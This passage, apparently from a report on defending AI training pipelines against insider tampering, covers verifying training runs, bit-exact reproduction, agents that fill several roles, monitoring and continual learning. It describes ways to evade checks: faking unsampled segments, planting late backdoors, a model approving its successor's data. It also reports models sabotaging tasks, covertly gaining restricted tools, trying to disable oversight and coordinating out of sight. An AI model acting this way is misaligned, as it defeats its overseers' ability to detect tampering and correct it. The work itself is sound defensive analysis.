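One solution is to repeat only short stretches of the run and accept a small mismatch. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a check so that a developer could prove it had trained a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way and records the data used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and measures how far apart the results are. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid log as

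*d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is a checkpoint, *x*ᵢ is the data that follows it, *g* is the training procedure, *d* is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. Since each stretch starts from a recorded checkpoint, rounding differences have little time to grow.

In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the verifier repeats the largest weight updates in each epoch (one pass through the data). This is a sensible way to find a swapped checkpoint, because a swap will probably look like an unusually large update. But other researchers later constructed false logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. A fixed rule for choosing which segments to repeat helps an attacker, who can train those segments honestly and fake the others.

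Those attackers wanted to claim training that they had not done. An insider at an AI company can use the company's chips and doesn't need to save on computing. She wants to hide a few dishonest steps among thousands of honest ones, so the tolerance is a bigger problem. Suppose honest repeats of a 1,000-step segment differ from the recorded weights by up to 1% of the distance the weights moved. If she changed the data in five steps, the effect might be smaller than that and the check would pass. In a 50-step segment, the same five steps would be a tenth of the training and much harder to hide.

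*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) fixes the problem of predictable selection. At the end of each epoch, the trainer publishes a hash of all the epoch's checkpoints, after which it can no longer change them. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier repeats. The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own training run. This method worked well in tests, rejecting between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. However, the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and nobody knows whether a tolerance that works at that size would be tight enough for a frontier model.

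Nguyen and colleagues also tested a check that needs less computation, which looks for anomalies in statistics recorded at each step. It caught strong tampering with the gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights), but only repeating the computation exposed an invented run that replayed statistics from a genuine one.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to verify the data without repeating the whole training run. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance. The verifier then checks which examples the model fits unusually well at a given point in training. Models temporarily fit recently seen examples better than others, so this helps to show whether the claimed data was in use at that point. Donaghy and colleagues object that methods like this give only a probability and could miss a backdoor, since a few documents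 may be enough to plant one.

The committed seed is useful in any case. An insider who is allowed to pick the seed could try a hundred and keep the one that gives the result she wants, and a second team would reproduce that result. The log keeper should therefore draw the seed after the data approver has signed the package.

### Making the weights match exactly

No tolerance is necessary if both runs produce the same bits. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh described one way to achieve this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer and the verifier both calculate at higher precision than the model needs and round at set steps. Two GPUs then round to the same value, except sometimes when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two possible values. In those cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.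 The researchers reproduced models of 23 million and 117 million weights exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU. A verifier using this method should follow a recorded decision only when its own number is close to the halfway point. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could use the records to steer the weights.

Donaghy and colleagues worked at a larger scale. They wrote software that adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip, always rounds in the same way and calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 48 GPUs about 28 days. Anyone can repeat a single step of that run on an ordinary GPU, processor or Apple computer and get identical bits. But the software ran 5.2 times slower than well-optimised standard software on the full cluster, and 6.8 times slower on one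 machine with eight GPUs. Hashing the complete state of the run took another 6 seconds of each 28-second step, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this by hashing on the GPU.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead for 4-bit training. Numbers in this format have so few digits that the chip can usually add up their products without rounding. Their software quickly tests each sum and recalculates any that may not be exact. An exact sum has only one correct value, so the result doesn't depend on the order of addition or the maker of the chip. Their 8-billion-weight model was identical whether trained on AMD or NVIDIA chips, and with one GPU or four. On larger inputs, the method made training 12% to 61% slower than the same format without the guarantee, though often still faster than the common 16-bit format. But the experiment ran for 200 steps on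 at most four GPUs, and a frontier run is far longer and larger.

Exact repetition adds much less overhead when the second team uses the same type and number of chips and divides the work in the same way. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core under these conditions.

The original run has to use the exact method too, so the company pays the overhead on all of its training as well as on the part it repeats. If the method adds a fraction *o* to the running time and the second team repeats a fraction *f* of the run, the total cost, relative to ordinary training, is

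(1 + *o*)(1 + *f*)

If *f* is 5%, the total is 7% above normal with NVIDIA's overhead and 69% above normal with the highest overhead that Rhyner and colleagues report for larger inputs. With the software from Donaghy and colleagues, the total is about 5.5 times normal. A frontier developer might accept a 7% increase but would almost certainly refuse a total 5.5 times normal.

Developers also have a commercial reason to want exact repetition. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, that compares two runs bit by bit and finds the first operation where they differ. ByteDance has used it in pretraining and post-training to diagnose more than twenty faults, some of which took minutes to find instead of days. Some of the faults were hardware errors that silently corrupted the computation, so a mismatch is not proof of tampering.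 The second team should run the segment a third time on other machines, and the model should not be released until somebody can explain the difference.

### Repeating reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the second team can load the data from storage. In reinforcement learning, most of the data does not exist until the model generates its answers, and one different word early on can change every later answer. The team could instead load the recorded answers and scores and repeat only the weight updates. This takes less compute, but it would miss an insider who had edited the answers or raised the scores of those that favoured her principal. Recalculating every score with the approved reward catches raised scores, but the team has to generate the answers again to catch edited ones.

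There has been some progress on making results repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, which got identical answers from an 8-billion-weight model in 1,000 repeated runs. The first version made generation much slower, but another team's later version reduced the overhead to about 34%. This overhead may not always be necessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two common programs already generated identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, except with some models stored in whole-number formats.

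The software that generates answers also has to calculate the same probabilities as the software that trains on them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found a large gap between the two sets of probabilities and closed it by making both programs add numbers in the same order. According to Rhyner and colleagues, this method slows generation by 22% to 63%. *Reproducibility*, from the documentation of the language-model software vLLM, explains how to repeat a whole reinforcement-learning run bit for bit, but its example model has only 0.5 billion weights.

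### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a run has *N* segments, an insider has altered *m* of them, and the second team repeats *n* chosen at random. The chance that it repeats at least one altered segment is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* segments out of *N*. Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, in which *s* is the share of altered segments and *k* the number repeated. It gives slightly lower values. The table applies the exact formula to a run with 1,000 segments.

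| Altered segments | Chance of finding one after 50 repeats | Chance of finding one after 260 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 95% |
| 50 | 93% | over 99.9% |

If the insider alters only one segment, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the team repeats, so the team would have to repeat 950 segments to have a 95% chance. The insider chooses how many segments to alter, and one may be enough. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, and most steps in the run by Donaghy and colleagues used 4.7 million, so all 250 would fit in one such step. It is unclear whether a backdoor planted in a single step would last.

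Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so an insider has a reason to plant one late in the run. The second team could repeat the last 20 segments every time, along with 30 chosen at random from the rest. It could also repeat the segments with the largest updates, as Jia and colleagues do, in case a large update comes from a swapped checkpoint.

A program can run some checks on every segment using very little compute. It can confirm that each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and that the hash of its recorded data matches the hash of the approved data. An insider then cannot swap a checkpoint between two segments undetected. They have to hide the change inside a segment by recording a final checkpoint that the honest computation would not produce, and repeating that segment reveals it.

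A low chance of detection may still discourage someone who expects to lose her job or go to prison if she is caught. The chance also grows with each run she alters. An insider who alters one segment in each of ten runs has about a 95% chance of being detected if the second team repeats 26% of each run, and about a 40% chance if it repeats 5%. A foreign intelligence service that needs to succeed only once may accept the chance of detection in a single run.

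### What to store

Checkpoints take up most of the storage. In the run by Donaghy and colleagues, each weight takes two bytes. Continuing the run exactly where it left off requires another eight bytes per weight for the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. A checkpoint is therefore about 16 gigabytes. They kept one every 100 steps, about 810 in total, for 13 terabytes of storage.

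A model with 5 trillion weights would need 50 terabytes per checkpoint at ten bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 50 petabytes. The 100 trillion tokens of training data would take up only about 0.4 petabytes at four bytes each. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to consider recording the weights, gradients, optimizer state, seeds and data at every step, but they expect this to create major storage problems. Over 80,000 steps, the weights and optimizer state alone would take up 4 exabytes, 80 times as much as the 1,000 checkpoints.

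A developer can save storage space by keeping checkpoints further apart, but each repeated segment then takes longer to compute. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) treats the distance between checkpoints as a tradeoff between storage and computing time.

Nguyen and colleagues save space by deleting checkpoints during the run. After each epoch's draw, the trainer keeps only the checkpoints for the chosen segments, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. Suppose the large run holds a draw after every ten segments and selects 50 of the 1,000 in total. It needs space for about ten recent checkpoints and two for each selected segment, or about 110 checkpoints and 5.5 petabytes.

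If the company fixes the total number of draws at 50 and reveals them as training proceeds, an insider can count them and act when none are left. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Giving every segment an independent 5% chance of being drawn avoids it, because earlier draws then don't help predict later ones.

Deleting checkpoints conflicts with the earlier advice to keep them for as long as any descendant of the model is in use. Exact repetition makes the conflict less serious, because the company can recompute a deleted checkpoint from an earlier one. To do this, it needs the data order, the seed, the exact version of every program and a record of any changes engineers made during the run. The run by Donaghy and colleagues stopped and restarted six times, and an automatic rule skipped ten steps when the gradients became too large. A second team has to know about all of this,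 or its weights will not match. An unrecorded change to a setting will also cause a mismatch if the team repeats that segment.

### Which runs to repeat in full

Repeating an entire pretraining run takes as much computing as the original, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a study of how outsiders could verify large training runs. Few companies would use that much computing on a check, or keep a finished model waiting for it. They can repeat a sample of the run's segments much faster, because each segment starts from a saved checkpoint and can be rerun independently. If a 90-day run has 1,000 segments, each takes a little over two hours on the full cluster. Repeating 50 takes about four and a half days of cluster time, which the company can spread over spare machines while the main run continues.

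Fine-tuning runs can be small enough to repeat in full. The update about medicine questions has 24,500 examples, and training on each three times at about 1,000 tokens apiece takes 74 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 100 trillion in the large pretraining run. A company could repeat such a run and find a single altered step with near certainty, even if the exact software were seven times slower. Post-training is also where one person can most easily tamper with a model, so this is the best use of the method. Large reinforcement-learning runs take much more compute, and a company may have to sample those, as it does with pretraining.

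Even a full repetition covers only the stage that the second team repeats. If the original fine-tuning run started from a backdoored pretrained checkpoint, the second run will start from the same checkpoint and end with the same backdoor.

### A poisoned recipe gives the same poison twice

If the data approver misses 90 poisoned examples among the 24,500 and the second team repeats the run perfectly, both models will comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger, and their hashes will match. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method checks whether a run followed the declared procedure, not how the scientist arrived at that procedure. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that an audit does not remove biases from a model.

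| Tampering | Would repeating the run reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Adding an unapproved dataset at launch | Yes, if the team repeats the segment that used it |
| Replacing a checkpoint during training | Yes, if the team repeats that segment |
| Changing a setting without recording it | Yes, if the team repeats that segment |
| Poisoned examples that the approver accepted | No |
| An approved reward that favours one person | No |
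| A backdoor in the starting checkpoint | No, unless the team also repeats the earlier run |
| Malicious code in software that both teams use | No |
| A new system prompt after training | No |

A matching result from the second team could do harm if the release authority took it as evidence that the model is safe. The record should state only that the approved package produces these weights.

If a company has repeated its whole fine-tuning run and the model behaves strangely a year later, the cause must be in the approved package, the starting checkpoint or the shared software. Investigators can look there and do not have to consider files that nobody recorded.

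The second team can also leave out some of the training data. If five people contributed to the 1,500 new examples about medicines, the team could train five more models, each without one person's work, and see which model lacks the strange behaviour. This identifies the source of a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, but it would not uncover a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, since all the models would look normal.

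For data from public sources, the second team can repeat the preparation as well as the training. It downloads the stored originals, runs the approved filters and compares the hash of the result with that of the approved dataset. Processing text involves little or no rounding, so the hashes should match exactly. This catches files that someone added after filtering, but it can't check examples that employees or contractors wrote.

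### How independent the second team is

Two teams can get matching results because they share the same fault. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles a login program, and adds the code that does this when it compiles a new version of itself, even if the source code of both is clean. Everyone who builds the login program with that compiler gets the same backdoor. Similarly, if a data-loading program inserts poisoned examples at step 40,000 of a training run, a second team using that program will train on them too.

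Writing separate software is difficult because the results have to match to the last bit. Data loading is the easiest part. In the run by Donaghy and colleagues, the order of the data depends only on the seed and a list of files, so a second team could write its own loader from a written description and check that it produces the same sequence of tokens. The arithmetic is harder because Donaghy and colleagues rely on a proprietary library, which outsiders still have to trust when they repeat a step on their own computers. Exact sums are more promising because any correct program must get the same answer. For now, a developer could at least have the second team compile the training software itself from reviewed source code and use machines that the first team cannot administer.

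Like the evaluators, the second team should fetch the data and checkpoints from write-once storage instead of accepting copies from the researcher whose run is under review. A program should compare the hashes and log the result, so that nobody on the team can report a false match.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the verifier carries out the procedure honestly, and leave a colluding verifier to future work. A company cannot make that assumption, so it should count the second team when it calculates the collusion threshold. For example, an administrator of the training cluster might be able to alter a run on her own. If another team repeats the whole run, she needs an accomplice there, and the threshold for that path rises from 1 to 2. If the team repeats only a random 5%, she has a 95% chance of getting one altered segment through alone, so the threshold for that path stays at 1, though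 she now risks being caught. Either way, a manager who directs both teams may be able to influence both results, so the second team should report to someone who has no stake in the release date.

An outside team would be more independent, but Shavit notes that a developer would probably refuse to show outsiders its data, weights and settings. The 2020 proposal solves part of this problem by having the developer publish hashes of all the training data and reveal only the data for the segments that the verifier repeats. But the verifier still needs the checkpoints for those segments, and each checkpoint is a complete copy of the model at that point in training. A developer unwilling to let its weights leave the building could let outsiders choose the segments and watch the comparison while its own second team runs the computation.

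## AI research agents that work across several roles

A second team adds little independence if both teams hand the work to the same AI model. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research or engineering tasks with some autonomy, such as writing training code. Suppose the researcher who wants to fix the assistant's refusals about medicines asks an agent to write the 1,500 new examples. The busy data approver asks an agent to check them for problems. The run launcher has an agent check the configuration, and the evaluator has one grade the finished model's answers. All four people sign off without breaking any rule in the role matrix, but they all rely on copies of one model.

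When a company's researchers and approvers use copies of the same AI model, one model performs duties that the company has divided among its staff. If somebody has tampered with the model, or if training gave it a goal that nobody intended, every copy has the same fault. The approver's copy might then pass a bad example for the same reason that the researcher's copy wrote it.

### How much of the work agents already do

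The most detailed figures are Anthropic's, about its own work. According to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code. Anthropic thinks it is slightly too low because the lines not credited to Claude include some that Claude wrote and some that programs generated.

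At Anthropic, Claude already writes code, reviews it and grades coding sessions. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge, and when Anthropic measures how often its coding agent succeeds, a Claude judge decides which sessions count as successes. People still review code, and the judge only produces statistics, so Claude is not approving its own work unchecked. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were mistakes, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would catch a flaw that another copy of Claude had planted.

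Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers more than code. Its index rates research and development tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where humans play none. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that no area had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform.

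Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: no standard method exists, and having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Other developers may divide the work differently.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a newer, outside check, though it concerns the pace of progress rather than the share of work that Claude does. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the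 increase. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

### Agents as insiders

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm. It applies the same definition to AI systems, which need not have humanlike intentions to meet it. Martin and Mercer note that what looks like deceit by a language model may result from ambiguous instructions or patterns in its training data. The difference matters less to a developer than it might seem, because an agent that spoils a dataset by accident can do as much harm as one that spoils it in pursuit of a goal.

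Most known human insiders turned against their employers after they joined, so vetting at recruitment would have missed them. Similarly, a developer cannot test a model once and trust it from then on, because a new version, new instructions or new tools may change how it behaves.

Internal agents can reach many of the systems an insider would want to access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists training infrastructure, model weights, evaluation pipelines and security controls among the systems a company's own models can often access. It also warns that a rogue model could sabotage the next generation of models by poisoning the data, reinforcement-learning environments or evaluations it helps to produce, or by corrupting the AI graders that score answers.

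*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo about AI in the US government, reviews experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, covertly gained access to restricted tools and tried to disable oversight. Most of this happened in tests designed to provoke it, and the memo cautions that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Its main criticism is that most official definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover AI.

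Newer AI rules cover risks from AI research agents. The European Union's code of practice commits signatories to protecting against insider threats, including sabotage by models, and to telling the European AI Office how they use a model in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models. The reporting requirement is useful here because, to meet it, a developer has to find out where one model fills several roles. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are less specific, requiring large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

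### Borrowed permissions

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the account of the person who started it. The agent can then do anything that person can do, and the log records its actions under that person's name. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text, and it found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The access was justified, but an agent with such access may also be able to restart a run with different data.

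Agents can start other agents too, so a developer needs a rule for the whole chain. The simplest is that permissions may only shrink:

permissions(new agent) ⊆ permissions(whoever started it) ∩ permissions(task)

A new agent gets at most the permissions that its task needs and that the person or agent starting it already has. If a researcher may both edit datasets and launch experiments, an agent she asks to remove duplicate examples from one dataset should be able to edit only that dataset and should not be able to launch experiments.

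An agent must inherit the conflicts of interest of the person or agent that started it. If a researcher may not approve a dataset because she wrote part of it, no agent she starts may approve it either. A newly started agent also appears to have no history, so one agent could write a dataset and shut down, and another copy of the same model could start a minute later and approve it. The system should therefore attach the history to the model and the responsible person, not to the individual session.

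Agents also make it easy to keep submitting datasets until the system assigns a friendly approver. Writing the 45 harmless datasets in the earlier example would take a person weeks and might look odd, but a group of agents could do it in an afternoon. They could also run a thousand variations of a document through a data filter overnight. Limits on submissions and trial runs should therefore apply to the combined total from all of one person's agents.

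### Counting models as parties

The collusion threshold is the smallest number of people who could together get a tampered model into use. This definition is too narrow once agents hold permissions, so a developer can count parties instead of people. Each person is one party, and all copies of one model together are one party. Models that share a parent or fine-tuning data also count as one party until the developer has evidence that they fail independently, since related models can pass hidden traits to each other. The threshold is then the smallest number of parties that together hold every permission needed to tamper with a model and get it into use.

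Under separation of duties, an agent's permissions count as held by both the model and anyone who can give the agent instructions. The model might be unsound, and a person could misuse the agent even if the model is sound.

The earlier team covered five permissions with five people and reached a threshold of 3. The first role edits data and launches runs, the second launches runs and approves data, the third approves data and signs evaluations, the fourth signs evaluations and releases models, and the fifth releases models and edits data. Suppose agents that run on one model fill three of these roles.

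| Roles that the model fills | Permissions the model holds | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| First, second and third | All except release | 2 |
| First, second and fourth | All five | 1 |

The threshold falls to 2 for five of the ten possible choices of the three roles and to 1 for the other five, although the company's chart still shows five separate roles. If each of the five roles had one permission that no other role had, the threshold would fall from 5 to 3.

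A company that leaves release to humans can give agents only the first three roles, so its threshold is 2. The effective threshold may be lower. If the person in the fifth role decides on release from evaluations that the model signed in the third, she may unknowingly release a tampered model without anyone having deliberately helped it.

Giving one of the three roles to a second, unrelated model does not raise the threshold, because the first model still fills the other two and one suitable person holds whatever permissions those two roles lack. The threshold returns to 3 only if three unrelated models fill the three roles and nobody directs more than one of them.

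A developer can partly test the claim that two models are unrelated by checking how often they miss the same examples. Suppose two models review the same 2,000 planted examples and each misses 10% of them. If they fail independently, both will miss about 20 of the same examples. If they miss the same 160, the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what gets past the first, compared with 90% of the examples overall.

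That test measures only ordinary errors, so two models could disagree about many of the planted examples and still share a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them. The developer therefore also needs records showing that the models share no parent model or fine-tuning data. Models from different companies will usually meet that condition, although both may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

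Relying on one model also makes it harder for a company to cope with losing that model. The memo by Pistillo and colleagues recommends defining which behaviour disqualifies a model and having a procedure for revoking its access. When a company suspends one dishonest employee, the others can keep working. But evidence against one copy of a model applies to every copy, so the company in the example would have to remove the model from all three roles at once. It may hesitate to do that unless people or another model can take over.

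### Influence between agents

Counting parties deals with agents that have a common origin, but agents with different origins can still affect each other through the files and messages they exchange. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege does not account for this because it is applied to each agent's permissions separately. The theory adds a test of what agents could do together.

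It begins with a tree of the company's resources, in which divisions contain teams and teams contain files. The distance between two actions depends on where their resources are in the tree:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* · 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources. It is 0 for the whole company, 1 for a division and 2 for a team. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. When *F* is 1.75, the distance between two files is about 0.05 if they are in the same team, 0.22 if they are in different teams of one division, and 0.875 if they are in different divisions.

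One agent can influence another if it can write something the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. For shared files, the size of the influence is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For messages, it is the greatest distance between any permission of one agent and any permission of the other. If the influence reaches a threshold θ set by the security team, the analyst draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

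A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a fixed distance, policy explicitly allows each arrow, and no pair of agents meets the definition of collusion. A pair meets it if one agent's approval opens access for the other and arrows lead from either to the other, or if arrows connect them and bring together areas that the company wants to keep apart. An agent that can approve its own access is reported separately, as a separation-of-duties problem.

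In data review, an approving agent has to read what the writing agent submits, so some influence is unavoidable. If both agents can use only the data team's files, the influence is at most about 0.05. This is below the θ of 0.2, so there is no arrow and the pair passes. If the approving agent can also read the release tests in another division, the influence rises to 0.875 and the pair counts as able to collude under the theory, even though neither permission looks alarming alone. A developer can use the test to find reviewers who have more access than their reviewing requires.

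The theory has limits, most of which Parisel acknowledges. It does not account for the order of events, and it treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart. It also treats all message channels alike, however well the company filters the messages. The results depend on someone describing the company's resources correctly and choosing a sensible θ. A flag is only a reason to examine a pair more closely. Checking 30,000 agents means comparing about 900 million ordered pairs, although agents with identical permissions and channels can share an entry.

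For a training team, the most important gap is that two copies of a model will respond to the same hidden trigger even if they share no files or messages and so have no arrow between them. The developer therefore has to count parties as well as draw arrows. An analyst who draws arrows only from the official permissions will also miss contact through unofficial channels. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another.

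### Remedies and their limits

Each agent should have its own identity, which records the model version, the responsible person, the agent that started it and the task. The agent's access should end with the task. Investigators can use these identities to distinguish what a researcher did from what her agents did. But an identity shows only which agent acted, and nobody can read the records of 30,000 agents.

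People see very little of this activity, according to Anthropic's figures. An online monitor checks every agent action on the platform before it takes effect. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week and passes about 50 to people. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore look at about one transcript in every one to two million.

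The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses forbidden actions. The company could find out by planting some and counting how many the monitor stops. An auditor should also ask which model runs the monitor, because if Claude monitors Claude, the same party does the work and checks it. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would be well placed to ask this, since they would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

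Using different models as author and reviewer removes the most obvious overlap between them, but the available reviewers all have drawbacks. A competitor's model would need access to confidential training data. A developer can run an openly available model on its own machines, but that model may be a weaker reviewer, and the developer may know little about how it was trained. One of the developer's older models was probably trained on some of the same data as the author. The developer can still use the author model as an extra reviewer, provided that review doesn't count towards the threshold.

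People should approve few enough actions that they can explain each approval. Someone who judged one agent decision every ten seconds would get through about 58,000 in a working month, so judging a billion in that time would take more than 17,000 people. The developer should reserve human approval for the actions that the role matrix already protects, such as accepting a dataset or releasing a model. A colleague can then pick approvals at random and ask the approver what changed, why, and what would have made her refuse, without letting her consult an agent's summary. If she cannot answer, the model in effect made the decision, and she should not count as a separate party.

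People lose their understanding of work they no longer do. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months. Another describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An approver can partly protect herself by reading a random sample of the data before the agent's summary, so that what she notices doesn't depend on the summary.

No agent should approve data for its own successor. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. If someone planted a loyalty in one model, that model could pass it on by approving the next model's data, without further help from that person. The ban has to include approving the reward and the release tests, and to cover the whole family of related models. Otherwise the company could have a slightly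 updated version approve what the original wrote.

This rule may exclude the company's best reviewer, since its newest model might notice faults that older models and tired people miss. As a compromise, the company could let the newest model raise objections but not approve examples, and a lack of objections would not count as approval. A person has to judge the objections because a tampered model might reject exactly the examples that would correct it.

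### Do agents make strict controls cheaper?

Agents arguably make separation of duties easier. People resent approval steps and find ways around them, as when a research lead submits data under a junior colleague's name. The company can pause an agent while it waits for approval and give the computing time to another task. An agent can also request access to one file for ten minutes, write a full explanation of every change, and read all 24,500 examples in a dataset where a person would sample 100. Few employees would accept a monitor that checked each of their actions before it took effect, but Anthropic already applies one to its agents.

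A company can test agents in ways that would be impractical with employees and would destroy their trust. The memo by Pistillo and colleagues recommends adversarial tests in the circumstances where a model will work. A developer could put an agent through a thousand simulated reviews, each with an opportunity to approve its own data, and count how often it does so.

These advantages mostly help the side that requests approval. The approver still has to read the work, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as agents write more code. Suppose a team goes from one update a month to eight, each with 1,500 new examples that together take 25 hours to read. The approver's reading rises from 25 hours a month to 200, more than a full-time job. She will be tempted to give it to an agent, and if that agent runs on the model that wrote the data, she has removed the separation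 her role was meant to provide.

The experiments with restricted tools suggest that agents may break a rule even though they cannot resent it. Telling an agent not to approve its own work is therefore not enough, and the system has to block the approval. The company also has to spend some of the time that agents save on more human review. It could require each project to supply approvers for other projects in proportion to the number of packages its agents submit, so that a team that wants eight updates a month has to provide enough reviewer hours for eight.

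## Models that keep training after release

A team that releases eight updates a month already needs more than one full-time person to read its data. Some products are now updated several times a day. At that pace, nobody can read all the data or have a release authority sign off on each version before users get it.

### What exists in late 2026

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a product can change after release, based on where the change is stored. The model's answers may depend on what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation, which has no effect after the conversation ends. The system may store notes and retrieve them in later conversations. Or the model's weights may change. Only the last is training. Ordinary chat feedback, such as telling a chatbot that it did a good job, does not change the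 weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

Companies market stored notes and changed weights in similar terms, so the difference is easy to miss. Meta's Muse Wonder models, announced in October 2026, have a stored-memory feature called Active Memory, which Anews' *Meta launches new AI models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes as retaining important information about a user and retrieving it when relevant. Someone can find and delete a harmful note, but nobody can do the same with an effect spread across the weights.

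The clearest case of a model whose weights keep changing after release comes from Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor said in September 2025 that it releases new versions of Tab throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accept or reject. ZenML (2025) puts the cycle at one and a half to two hours. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. The paper describes the steps and several mistakes, but does not give the pass marks for the tests or name who sets them. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor in August and the app became Grok Build on 30 November, so the interval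 may have changed since.

Other claims are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.2, his company's chatbot, could "learn rapidly" and would improve every week, with release notes. The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) notes that the internal improvements were not fully disclosed. The weekly versions might come from users' conversations or from ordinary post-training by staff. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that, as of December 2025, no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

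Personalised weights exist mainly for organisations. The start-up Trajectory lets customers automatically retrain an open model on feedback from their own workplace. Inc. Russia names Harvey, whose models analyse contracts, and Nvidia among Trajectory's clients. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with some graded maths answers and a workspace for editing. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight reported sessions, the model submitted no edit. Each session started again from the original weights, and nobody seems to have replicated the result. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced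 this way.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes language models that update their own weights during use while the shipped file stays the same. If such models reach products, the file's checksum would still match the approved one even though the running model behaved differently. The servers would also have to check the weights in memory.

A single widely used coding product with frequent weight updates is enough to create the problem, though such updates may remain uncommon. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case that models with long enough memory within a session may not need them.

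### The moment that disappears

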